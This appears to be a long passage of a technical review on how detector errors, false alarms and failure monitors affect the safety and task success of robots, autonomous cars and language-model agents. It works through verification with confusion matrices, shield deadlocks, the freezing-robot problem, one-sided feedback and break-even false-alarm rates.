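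Two studies measured the timing of detections. *Following the Flow* (2026) tested detectors of small objects on event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Existing detectors often produced short bursts of hits separated by periods with few hits. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system that recognises roadworks and adjusts a car's speed. Its warning switched on 81 frames (2.7 seconds) too early or too late on average, with a median of 39 frames. A warning that is 81 frames late means 81 misses in a row, and a car at 30 metres a second travels 81 metres in that time. Part of the error comes from the test itself, because people disagree about where a work zone begins.

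If failures come in runs, several frames should also reveal them better than one. *TRIM* (2026) tested this with a monitor that checks a detector's internal activity for signs of failure. When the monitor had to catch 95% of failures, eight frames of history lowered its false-alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4%. The history helped a little, but a shield could hardly use a monitor that raises an alarm in about three quarters of cases without a failure.

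The length of a run of missed detections can matter more than the overall miss rate. In the simulated car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions became rarer as the detection rate for the car ahead rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

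To argue that a vehicle is safe, engineers therefore have to relate errors in single frames to errors in sequences of frames. *The missing link* (2021) proposes doing this with a separate formula for each condition, such as rain. In its example, rain makes the system misjudge an oncoming vehicle's position in several successive frames, so the system gets the vehicle's speed wrong and makes a dangerous left turn.

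### From a confusion matrix to a probability

Counting looks is enough when one hit settles the matter. Often, though, each report changes what the agent does next, and with it how many looks remain. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) published an early method for this case in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. It starts from a confusion matrix C, a table in which C(y, x) is the probability that the detector outputs y when the truth is x. The method has five steps:

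1. Fix the truth x, e.g. that there is a pedestrian on the pavement.
2. For each state s of the agent and each possible output y, work out the next state, K(s, y), that the controller K would choose.
3. Add C(y, x) to the probability of moving from s to that next state.
4. Repeat this for all states and outputs. The result is a Markov chain, i.e. a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them and no choices left to make.
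5. Give the chain and the rule, written in temporal logic, to a model checker (a program that computes the probability that a run of the chain obeys the rule).

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

P(s → s′) = sum of C(y, x) over all outputs y for which K(s, y) = s′

Badithela and colleagues prove that the probability computed on the chain equals the probability that the system obeys the rule, assuming that the truth does not change during a run and that the controller treats each output as correct. The chain also draws a new output from the matrix at every step, which makes the errors independent.

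### The car and the pedestrian

Their example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement next to cell 57. The pavement holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car has three rules:

- If there is a pedestrian, it must stop at cell 56.
- If there is no pedestrian, it must not stop at cell 56.
- It must not stop at any earlier cell.

The first rule guards against misses and the second against false alarms, so the method measures the harm from both errors as a probability of breaking a rule. The main confusion matrix, CM 1, describes a poor detector that fails to recognise a pedestrian a third of the time:

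| Detector's output | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Speed is the number of cells the car moves per step, and it can change by at most 1 each step. When the output is "empty", the car speeds up to its maximum. When it is "other object", the car slows to a speed of 1 and continues. When it is "pedestrian", the car follows a controller generated automatically from the rules.

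A car is generally less likely to stop for a pedestrian when its initial or maximum speed is higher. A fast car takes fewer readings before cell 56 and needs more steps to stop, so it has fewer chances to recover from an error. A slow car is unlikely to get the several "empty" readings in a row that it needs to gain much speed, but one wrong reading just before cell 56 can still make it miss its stop.

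The extremes can be worked out by hand. A car with a maximum speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only its reading at cell 55 matters, and it stops for the pedestrian with probability 10/15, or about 67%. A car that starts at cell 1 with a speed of 10 has no room to spare. It must slow down at every step, since 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells takes it exactly to cell 56. "Pedestrian" and "other object" both slow it down during the first nine steps, but the last reading has to be "pedestrian". The probability is

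(12/15)⁹ × (10/15) ≈ 0.0895

or about 9% (the paper misprints this as 0.895).

Correlated errors would help the fast car. If the detector gave the same output throughout the approach, the car would stop whenever that output was "pedestrian", so its chance of stopping would be 67% instead of 9%. Correlation makes an unbroken series of correct readings more likely, which helps an agent that needs such a series. It is harmful when one correct reading is enough, as it is for the robot and its spill. A controller that kept braking after one "pedestrian" reading would rely less on an unbroken series, but it would also keep braking after a false alarm.

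Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's precision and recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none. Under their formula for building the matrix, a detector with 90% recall and 60% precision makes the slow car stop for 90% of pedestrians, but also in 30% of cases with no pedestrian. With 60% recall and 90% precision, the figures are 60% and about 3%. Neither maximal recall nor maximal precision satisfies all three rules, so the choice between them depends on how much each rule matters.

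### What later analyses added

Later work applied this approach to real networks and dropped some of its simplifications. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used it on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centre line and its heading error from camera images. The confusion matrices came from 11,108 test samples.

A single matrix averages over conditions that may last for a whole journey. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, therefore made separate matrices for bright and dark images. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability that an aircraft that had probably started straight and centred would stray too far from the centre line or its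 heading within 40 steps:

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark throughout | 55.1% |
| pooled data, lighting drawn anew at each step | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. It is less misleading as an average, since an even mix of all-bright and all-dark journeys would give about 29%. But an operator who saw only the pooled figure would not learn that keeping the aircraft off dark taxiways removes most of the risk.

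Detection depends on distance as well as light. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 follow-up by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray in which the confusion matrix depends on the distance to the object. They object that the follow-up still treats estimated probabilities as exact. Their method divides the distance into bins, computes a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin, and widens the interval to allow for changes within the bin. The model checker then returns a range for the collision probability instead of a single number.

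The test used a driving simulator and a car that brakes when a current object detector, YOLO11, reports an obstacle. The model used 181,000 detection results from drives at a constant speed. In 500 separate runs at 20 metres a second, starting 50 metres from the obstacle, the car crashed 330 times, or 66%. The range from the full method contained the true risk at every bin width tested. Without the widening, it did so only for narrow bins, and a model built from single estimates never did. However, the full method's range can be very wide. The model also treats detection reports as independent of each other at a given distance, so it doesn't represent a cause that hides the obstacle for the whole approach.

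### How a small risk grows

A probability for one approach to one hazard says little about a year of operation. If each trip ends in a violation with probability λ, and the trips are independent, the probability of at least one violation in n trips is

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

False alarms accumulate in the automaton by the same formula. Suppose that on every trip the delivery robot crosses one spill, photographs it three times and then drives to the clean room. The three versions of a detector with a 10% miss rate give these results:

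| Cause of the misses | λ | 10 trips | 100 trips | 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| a tenth from a shared cause | 1.07% | 10% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| all from a shared cause | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even with independent misses, a violation within 1,000 trips is more likely than not. To keep that risk to 1%, λ would have to be about 0.001%, or one violation in 100,000 trips.

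Watson and colleagues prove a version of the formula that does not require independent segments. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's likely starting positions limits the risk in one segment to ε, and the condition holds again at the end of every error-free segment. Then the risk over k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet in bright light, they establish a limit of 1% per 20-step segment, so the risk is at most 9.6% over ten segments and 63% over a hundred. If the light can change unpredictably between segments, the limit is 30.6% per segment, and the bound passes 50% after two segments. The true risk may be lower than these bounds.

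The robot's table assumes that failures on different trips are independent. A cause that lasts from trip to trip concentrates the violations, as the glossy tiles did with false alarms. Suppose the 10% risk arises because the camera cannot see water on the floors of one building in ten. After ten trips in each building, only 10% of the buildings will have had a violation, compared with 65% if the trips were independent. The average is one violation per building in both cases.

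## How does a false alarm become a detour, a deadlock or a lost task?

A false alarm about a hazard removes safe actions from the list that the shield permits, and the cost depends on which actions remain. Let Q(s, a) again be the quality of action a in situation s, q the true automaton state and q̂ the state of the shield's copy. The loss at that step is

loss = best Q(s, a) in allowed(s, q) − best Q(s, a) in allowed(s, q̂)

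If an equally good action remains, the loss is zero. At the other extreme, it can equal the whole value of the task.

### From no cost to lost work

If the shield wrongly marks the delivery robot as contaminated, the error doesn't affect the robot's trip back to the depot. But if the robot has a parcel for the clean room, it must first make a detour to the washing bay.

A deadline can turn the detour into a failure. If the direct trip takes 6 minutes and the detour adds 5, a robot with 15 minutes still delivers on time, but a robot with 10 minutes does not. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), robots had 90 seconds to reach a goal near people, and those using some navigation methods intruded less on people's space but ran out of time. In *CoopUQ* (2026), 94% of 48 trials with real robots and one to three pedestrians succeeded. The timeouts occurred mainly because the robot cautiously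 slowed down or went back and forth.

Repeated false alarms can also keep a robot going back and forth forever. Suppose a glossy tile lies between the washing bay and the clean-room door. If the camera mistakes the tile for a spill when the robot crosses it after washing, the robot is marked *contaminated* again and has to return to the bay. If this mistake happens independently with probability p on each crossing, the robot needs 1/(1 − p) washes on average, which is 1.05 for p = 5% and 20 for p = 95%. If the camera makes the mistake every time, the robot never delivers, even though both of the shield's guarantees, safety and an available action, hold throughout.

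A stuck state, in which the shield permits no action, can arise when a false alarm moves the shield's copy outside the winning region W. Inside W, the shield always permits at least one action. In the earlier example of the ramp before the door, where the robot may roll forward, suppose the model rules out spills on the ramp. The shield therefore lets a clean robot drive onto it. If the camera then reports a spill, the copy changes to *contaminated*, and the shield permits no action because none is certain to keep the robot out of the clean room.

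Designers have to decide what a shield does when it finds no safe action. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a default policy in that case. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that tolerates some risk. By default, it permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits every action within one percentage point of the safest. After a false alarm, such a shield ranks actions from the wrong state, so the one it ranks safest may be a needless retreat.

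The most expensive fallbacks throw away finished work. Suppose a job takes n steps in a row, and each step has an independent probability f of a false alarm. If an alarm costs only the current step, the job takes n/(1 − f) steps on average. If every alarm sends the robot back to the start, the average is

(1/(1 − f)ⁿ − 1) / f

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the two responses compare as follows:

| Length of the job | Average steps if an alarm costs one step | Average steps if an alarm restarts the job |
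|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 101 | 173 |
| 200 steps | 202 | 646 |
| 500 steps | 505 | about 15,100 |

Restarting is tolerable for short jobs but makes long ones almost impossible to finish. Saving progress halfway through the 200-step job would reduce the average time to finish it from 646 steps to 346, because each half would take an average of 173.

A count of false alarms is therefore of little use unless it separates minor responses from disruptive ones. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) separates them for software that monitors image classifiers after deployment. It counts a step as safe if the classifier's risk is already below the target, and a false intervention as "heavy" if it retrains the classifier or restores an older version on a safe step. Across three test sets, a method that adapts the classifier constantly intervened needlessly on 80% to 85% of safe steps, but never heavily.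 Retraining on a fixed schedule intervened needlessly on only 20% to 23% of safe steps, but 5% to 6% of safe steps involved a heavy intervention, so it could easily be the more disruptive method overall.

### How the layout decides

The layout of the building largely determines how severe a false alarm is. Take a simpler rule, "do not drive onto a spill", and suppose the robot must check k patches of dry floor in a corridor. An alarm on any patch closes the corridor. If each patch has an independent false-alarm probability f, and m separate corridors lead to the goal, the probability that alarms close all of them is

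[1 − (1 − f)ᵏ]ᵐ

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this gives:

| Patches per corridor | One corridor | Two corridors | Three corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 6% |

A second corridor helps a lot when each corridor has one critical patch. It helps less when both corridors are long, because there are many chances for a false alarm along a long corridor.

The second corridor also helps less if the errors share a cause, such as low sun on the same kind of floor. Suppose each corridor has one patch and a 5% chance of a false alarm, including a 1% chance that a shared cause triggers both alarms. Both corridors then close about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often as if the errors were independent. If every false alarm has a shared cause, both close 5% of the time, and the second corridor makes no difference.

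Under the clean-room rule, another route may not help after a false alarm, because the robot stays marked *contaminated* whichever route it takes. The single washing bay is then the bottleneck.

Shared false alarms can come from how a detector compresses images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study safety filters, which check a planner's actions much as shields do. Their filters work on a compressed form of the camera image. If a safe and an unsafe situation look identical after compression, the filter has to treat them alike.

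To measure the effect, they sort recorded actions into groups that look similar to the filter. A filter that makes one decision per group can refuse the hazards in a mixed group only by refusing its safe actions too. Mootz and colleagues prove that such a filter, if it accepts no recorded hazard, must refuse at least this share of the safe actions:

overlap = safe actions in groups that contain a hazard / all safe actions

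If 80 of 1,000 dry patches fell into the same groups as real spills, a filter of this kind that caught every spill would have a false-alarm rate of at least 8%. A finer classifier may separate some cases within a group, but it cannot use differences that the compression has removed.

A visual navigation experiment compared three designs under the same limit on the probability of accepting a hazard. The design with the least overlap, which used a separate network trained only on safety labels, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. The comparison covers only three designs in one task, but it links needless refusals directly to unreached goals.

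### Why most blocks are needless

As in the coffee-machine example, rare hazards lower the precision of even a good detector. Suppose a hazard is present in 1% of looks, and the detector reports 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other looks. In 10,000 looks, it produces these results:

| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

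Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are true. If the shield blocks an action at every alarm, 84% of its blocks are needless, because just 1 look in 100 contains a hazard.

In general, if p is the share of looks with a hazard, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of true alarms = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

With the same detector, 68% of alarms are correct if hazards are present in 10% of looks, but only 2% are correct if hazards are present in 0.1% of looks.

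If the detector found all 100 hazards, the share of alarms that are true would rise only from 16.1% to 16.8%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, with detection still at 95%, would raise it to 66%. When hazards are present in 1% of looks, true alarms outnumber false ones only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.96%.

The share of blocks that are needless also rises if the robot learns to avoid corridors that are often wet, so a high share does not prove that the detector has deteriorated. It also does not mean that the shield blocks most of the time. In the example, the shield interferes on only 5% of the looks without a hazard.

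### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the extreme case, the "freezing robot" problem, for robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

Growing uncertainty is the most obvious cause. Suppose two people are 3 metres apart and the planner's estimates of their sideways speeds may be off by up to 0.3 metres a second. After 5 seconds, each person's possible positions extend 1.5 metres to either side, which closes the gap between them. Each prediction may be reasonable by itself, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the result as a union of overly conservative predictions that together block every movement.

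Trautman and Krause, however, did not consider uncertainty the root of the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the full argument. A typical planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost, where the cost combines the length of the path with penalties for collisions:

expected cost of a path = sum over possible crowd movements of P(movement) × cost(path, movement)

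If the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk, the sum reduces to a single term, the cost of the path given those movements. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill the free space, and even the best available path has a high cost. Uncertainty raises the cost further by spreading each person's predicted position over a larger area. Better prediction can therefore postpone freezing but cannot prevent it in a dense enough crowd.

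The argument assumes that people will not change course for the robot. Trautman observes that pedestrians make room for each other, so a path that looks closed may open as the robot approaches. A shield can therefore raise a false alarm about a blocked path even if the detector has located everyone correctly. Detector errors add to the problem, since a planner also gives way to people who aren't there.

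Later experiments support the claim that accurate positions are not enough, but they cast doubt on assuming that people will cooperate. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested a geometric planner that received everyone's true position and velocity and assumed that others would share the work of avoiding collisions. In a simulated area of 3 by 3 metres, it reached the goal without a collision in 95.2% of runs with 11 pedestrians, but in 74.8% with 21. It also spent more of its time frozen with 21 pedestrians, measured as the share of time steps in which its speed was below a low threshold.

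Their own learned policy was frozen less than 1% of the time, and its collision-free success fell only from 96.2% to 86.4%. It reached the goal in more than 98% of runs at every density, so with 21 pedestrians it collided with someone on the way in at least 11% of runs. A policy with no hard safety rule can keep moving by taking such risks, which a shield is meant to prevent.

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation between robots and 80 people at two sites. Pairs of people built towers of blocks in a small workspace while a robot drove between them. The researchers scored how much each side did to avoid a collision. Zero was neutral, and a negative score meant moving closer to a collision. At the French site, the robot averaged 0.183 and the people 0.024. At the American site, which used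 a smaller robot, the robot averaged 0.032 and the people −0.041. People there often ignored the robot, and it sometimes got "stuck" near its goals.

More accurate predictions of where people would walk did not make the human-robot teams more productive either. So whether a robot gets stuck when its planner relies on people to make way may depend on the building.

### When stopping is dangerous

Excessive caution can also cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. In Trautman's tests in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, the planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for his best cooperative planner. A run counted as unsafe if Trautman had to stop the robot because a collision seemed imminent, so the figures depend on his judgement. He attributes the difference mainly to the first planner keeping the robot out of everyone's way. The robot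 crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them.

*CoopUQ* describes a similar danger, in which pedestrians surround the robot and block the free space, so that it may hit a nearby wall. A car might brake hard needlessly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count as a safety-critical mistake. Even the slow delivery robot could obstruct an evacuation if it stopped in a fire exit.

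### Why needless blocks go unnoticed

A violation usually leaves evidence, such as dirt on the clean-room floor, even if the shield's log shows a correct trip. A blocked action leaves no such evidence, because nobody finds out what would have happened:

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Shield permits the action | the violation may become visible | the safe result becomes visible |
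| Shield blocks the action | no result to observe | no result to observe |

In the base-rate example, the log contains 590 blocks that all look alike. An operator could believe that the shield had prevented 590 violations when it could have prevented at most 95. If engineers retrained the detector only on outcomes from permitted actions, they would have many examples of its misses but none of its false alarms.

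Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) traces its study to Helmbold and colleagues, who named the problem "apple tasting" because only tasting an apple reveals whether it is good. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the correct answer only if it predicted 1. For a shield, 1 would mean "permit". The learner succeeds if its regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule available to it, grows more slowly than the number of cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also selects the next case, much as a robot selects its route.

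Helmbold and colleagues proposed changing some predictions of 0 to 1 at random, less and less often as learning proceeds. For a shield, this would mean ignoring some blocks to learn whether they were needed, which carries real risk. If the robot in the base-rate example ignored one block in ten, it would discover about 50 needless blocks but also drive into 9 or 10 hazards. Sending a person to inspect the floor would provide the same information without that risk.

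The problem is worse when an agent learns with the shield active, because it never gathers experience in the blocked region. The evidence comes from shields with an inaccurate model of how the world responds to actions, not from faulty detectors, but both errors make the shield block safe actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds a shield from the agent's own experience. Early in training, the standard method for learning the model often classified safe actions as unsafe, which prevented necessary exploration. The paper therefore changes the method to let the agent try actions it has not seen before. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) likewise treats unseen actions as unsafe only in the final shield, after training, because doing so earlier would prevent exploration.

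Brorholt and colleagues explain why more training may not solve the problem. Their shield starts with wide ranges for the unknown probabilities and narrows them as data arrive. A cautious shield assumes the worst value in each range, so it treats an action the agent has hardly tried like one known to be risky and blocks both. The agent then never collects the data that could show the untested action is safe. In one test, agents with cautious shields followed narrow routes to the goal, while agents with no shield, or with a shield given the true probabilities, explored more freely around their paths.

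The lost reward can be large. In a task near a gravity well, agents trained with the cautious shield earned an average reward of 8.3, and about 4% of their episodes were unsafe. Agents trained with a shield that used the true probabilities earned 19.9, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. To collect the missing data, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action on 5% of training steps, even if the shield would block it. This resembles Helmbold's remedy and carries the same risk.

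An agent that learns from the shield's own feedback about blocked actions can also learn from its false alarms. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that received no such feedback failed to learn the safety rule, while agents penalized 100 points for each blocked action committed far fewer violations when the shield was strict. With a faulty detector, however, the same penalty would also teach the agent to avoid safe actions, and it might keep avoiding them after engineers had repaired the detector.

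Needless blocking can even make the learned behaviour less safe. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Brorholt and colleagues found that their cautious shields did not produce the safest policies. The agent first found an imperfect route and visited it repeatedly, which made it look safer than places the agent had rarely tried. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though the blocked region might have contained a safer one.

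## When does acting on alarms cost more than ignoring them?

A detector that is right most of the time can still leave an agent worse off if its false alarms do more harm than its correct alarms prevent. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this balance for robot arms. While the robot works, a monitor predicts whether the current attempt will fail, and an alarm ends the attempt or starts a recovery manoeuvre. Unlike a shield, the monitor enforces no safety rule, and a missed failure only wastes time, so the study's figures do not apply to a shield whose missed detections cause violations. The same method of weighing harm against benefit does apply to shields, because their alarms also have a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, a time of arrival and a response with drawbacks.

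### Restarting from saved states

The study used two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In 1,562 simulated episodes of tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, they failed 262 times. The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that adds disturbances to the standard tasks. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of its 481 episodes there, and π0.5 in 55 of 481.

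During each episode, the program saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted from these saved states 128,340 times to compare letting the policy continue with running the arm through a fixed script (freeze, sometimes lower and open the gripper, then retract) before the policy resumed. They used the ordinary logs to calculate the loss from a third response, which was to stop and reset the scene for a new attempt.

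A saved state is recoverable if at least one available response has an estimated 50% chance or better of completing the task in the time left. The last such state in an episode is its recoverability horizon. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures on LIBERO-Plus, only 14 contained a recoverable state when continuing was the only available response, and 34 did when the script was also available. But when the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT with random disturbances to its movements, 50 of 51 failures contained a state from which continuing would probably have worked, while only 43 contained one from which the script would have.

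Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the response as well as the state. Likewise, the delivery robot can recover from contamination at the clean-room door only if the washing bay has water.

When continuing was the only response, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the horizon. The horizon often comes early, though, at a median of step 44 out of 220 for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus. An alarm raised at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of that policy's recoverable failures.

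### The break-even false-alarm rate

For stop-and-reset, the study measures every cost in resets. It weights time so that a median successful episode costs 0.1 resets. The robot tries again after every reset until it completes the task.

A correct alarm saves less than one might expect. The failed attempt would have ended in a reset anyway, so the alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted before the timeout. If c is the cost of one step, T_f the length of a failed attempt and t_d the average step at which the alarm comes, the saving is

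c × (T_f − t_d)

A false alarm costs a reset and a whole new attempt, which may itself fail. The only compensation is that the robot skips the rest of the attempt it was about to complete. If C is the expected cost of completing a task without a monitor, T_s the natural length of the falsely stopped attempts and t_fa the average step of the false alarm, the cost is

K = 1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)

Now let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate on attempts that would have succeeded. An average attempt gains p × d × c(T_f − t_d) from correct alarms and loses (1 − p) × f × K to false ones. The two are equal at the break-even false-alarm rate

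f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c(T_f − t_d) / K

Below f*, acting on the alarms is cheaper than ignoring them, and above it ignoring them is cheaper. One of the monitors raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for some time. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, its figures are:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| failures per success, p/(1 − p) | 0.1372 / 0.8628 = 0.159 |
| share of failures caught, d | 0.879 |
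| time saved per caught failure | 220 − 133 = 87 steps, or 0.0897 resets |
| cost of a false alarm, K | 1 + 0.2972 − 0.0558 = 1.2414 resets |
| break-even rate, f* | 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.2414 = 1.01% |

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 100 attempts, it would catch about 12 of 14 failures, which saves 1.08 resets, and stop about 6 of 86 successes, which loses 7.77. The net loss is 6.68 resets, or 0.0835 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139) for each of the 80 attempts that still complete the task. This raises the cost of a completed task by 28% compared with using no monitor, even though two thirds of the alarms are correct. For π0.5, the same kind of monitor had a break-even false-alarm rate of 0.45% and an actual rate of 7.04%.

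Even if a detector recognised every failure at step 0, acting on its alarms would be worse than ignoring them once its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came. For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm at step 0 saves only 0.23 resets, while a false alarm wastes more than five times as many, and successes outnumber failures by six to one.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried giving resets less weight by valuing a successful episode at half a reset instead of a tenth, but the monitor still lost 0.055 resets per task. By the same formula, it would break even only if avoiding a reset were worth less than about four fifths of a successful episode.

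### Target rates and actual rates

The researchers had set the threshold on validation data so that the monitor would falsely stop 5% of successful episodes, but the rate rose to 7.25% on new episodes of the same tasks. Another monitor followed the design of *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector that reads the robot policy's internal features. With the same 5% target, it falsely stopped an average of 26.5% of successful episodes on tasks held out from its training, requiring about 0.5 extra resets per completed task.

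Designers usually set such thresholds at a level that few past successful runs' scores exceeded. The target then holds for new runs only if they resemble the old ones. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that break this condition, including clutter, different lighting and a reworded instruction. It adds deliberately altered runs to the data for training and for setting the threshold. On a real robot arm, this raised the F1 score of a SAFE detector from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. With the first policy, however, an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, higher than the improved detector.

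A monitor can meet its false-alarm target when the data it sees in use match the data used to set its threshold. In *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a threshold with a 5% target produced needless interventions in 4.8% of successful simulated episodes. Liu and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not cover a changed environment. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate where the robot will work and compare it with f*.

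Even a low false-alarm rate does not guarantee that a monitor is worth using. One monitor in *RESCUE* samples eight possible actions from π0.5 and raises an alarm when they disagree. It falsely stopped only 2.3% of successful episodes, roughly the highest rate at which an otherwise perfect detector would break even. But its correct alarms saved less than a perfect detector's would, and its estimated cost was 0.0235 resets per task higher than that of using no monitor.

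### Why the monitors looked good

Researchers usually judge a failure detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five detection and timing criteria, most of them versions of this measure, to 15 combinations of monitor and test condition. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks, but none of the 15 combinations achieved a lower cost than never intervening. This contrast is hard to dismiss, even though the checks use overlapping data and are not independent.

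Episode length explains part of this. Every failure in the study was a timeout at step 220, while successful episodes ended earlier, so a score that only counts steps separates the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000) without measuring anything about the robot. When the researchers used only an early part of each episode, the AUROC of the monitor that detects lack of movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A clock that stopped every attempt at step 168 also did better than this monitor when measured in resets, with an excess of 0.0038 that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

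The researchers also tried choosing thresholds that minimized cost instead of ones that gave a 5% false-alarm rate. In five of eight configurations, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new data, and in the other three it did not clearly beat doing nothing.

### When alarms pay

Acting on alarms is more likely to help when the policy fails often. On a weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT that failed in 34% of episodes, a SAFE-style monitor saved 0.043 resets per completed task. Across the two weakened versions, it saved resets in three of six evaluations. This benefit has a limit, because when failures are frequent, the attempt that follows a needless reset is likely to fail. On the version that failed in 58% of episodes, even a detector that caught every failure would save resets only if its false alarm rate stayed below about 10%.

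Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset also reduced the excess cost, by factors of 3.1 to 13.4. Acting on alarms still produced no clear gain on the two main test conditions.

*CheckVLA* tests a milder response to alarms, in which the policy rewrites its remaining actions while the arm keeps moving. Many robot policies issue a long sequence of actions and do not check the camera images again until it ends. *CheckVLA* predicts what the camera should see during the sequence and triggers a rewrite if the real images differ too much. In simulated tests with disturbances such as a slipping object, this rescued 16.9% of cases and harmed 2.8%. In episodes without added disturbances, success rose from 61.4% to 68.9%. A false alarm does little harm here because the robot keeps its progress and can continue with much the same plan.

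### Alarms about language-model agents

Accurate alarms can also fail to help software agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions.

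They describe the outcome with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failing tasks that intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of succeeding tasks that it turns into failures. With p again the share of tasks that fail without intervention,

change in success rate = p × recovery rate − (1 − p) × disruption rate

so intervening helps only if

p > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

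On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, three agents succeeded on 57% to 70% of tasks without the critic. Even the best form of intervention left one agent's success rate unchanged, lowered another's by 2 points and cut the third's from 64% to 38.5%. One agent failed far more often on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In a pilot with 50 tasks, its failure rate was 89%, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. The rule predicted a benefit because the failure rate exceeded the required 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. In the full test of 202 tasks, success rose as predicted, from 5.8% to 8.6%. However, the pilot's estimate of disruption rested on very few cases, because the agent succeeded on only about a tenth of the 50 tasks.

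The harm came almost entirely from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Asked which star of "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2", one agent knew the answer immediately. The critic interrupted it, then interrupted the search it began in response, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random times. Intervening only on tasks that would otherwise fail would have raised the success rate by just 4 to 8 percentage points.

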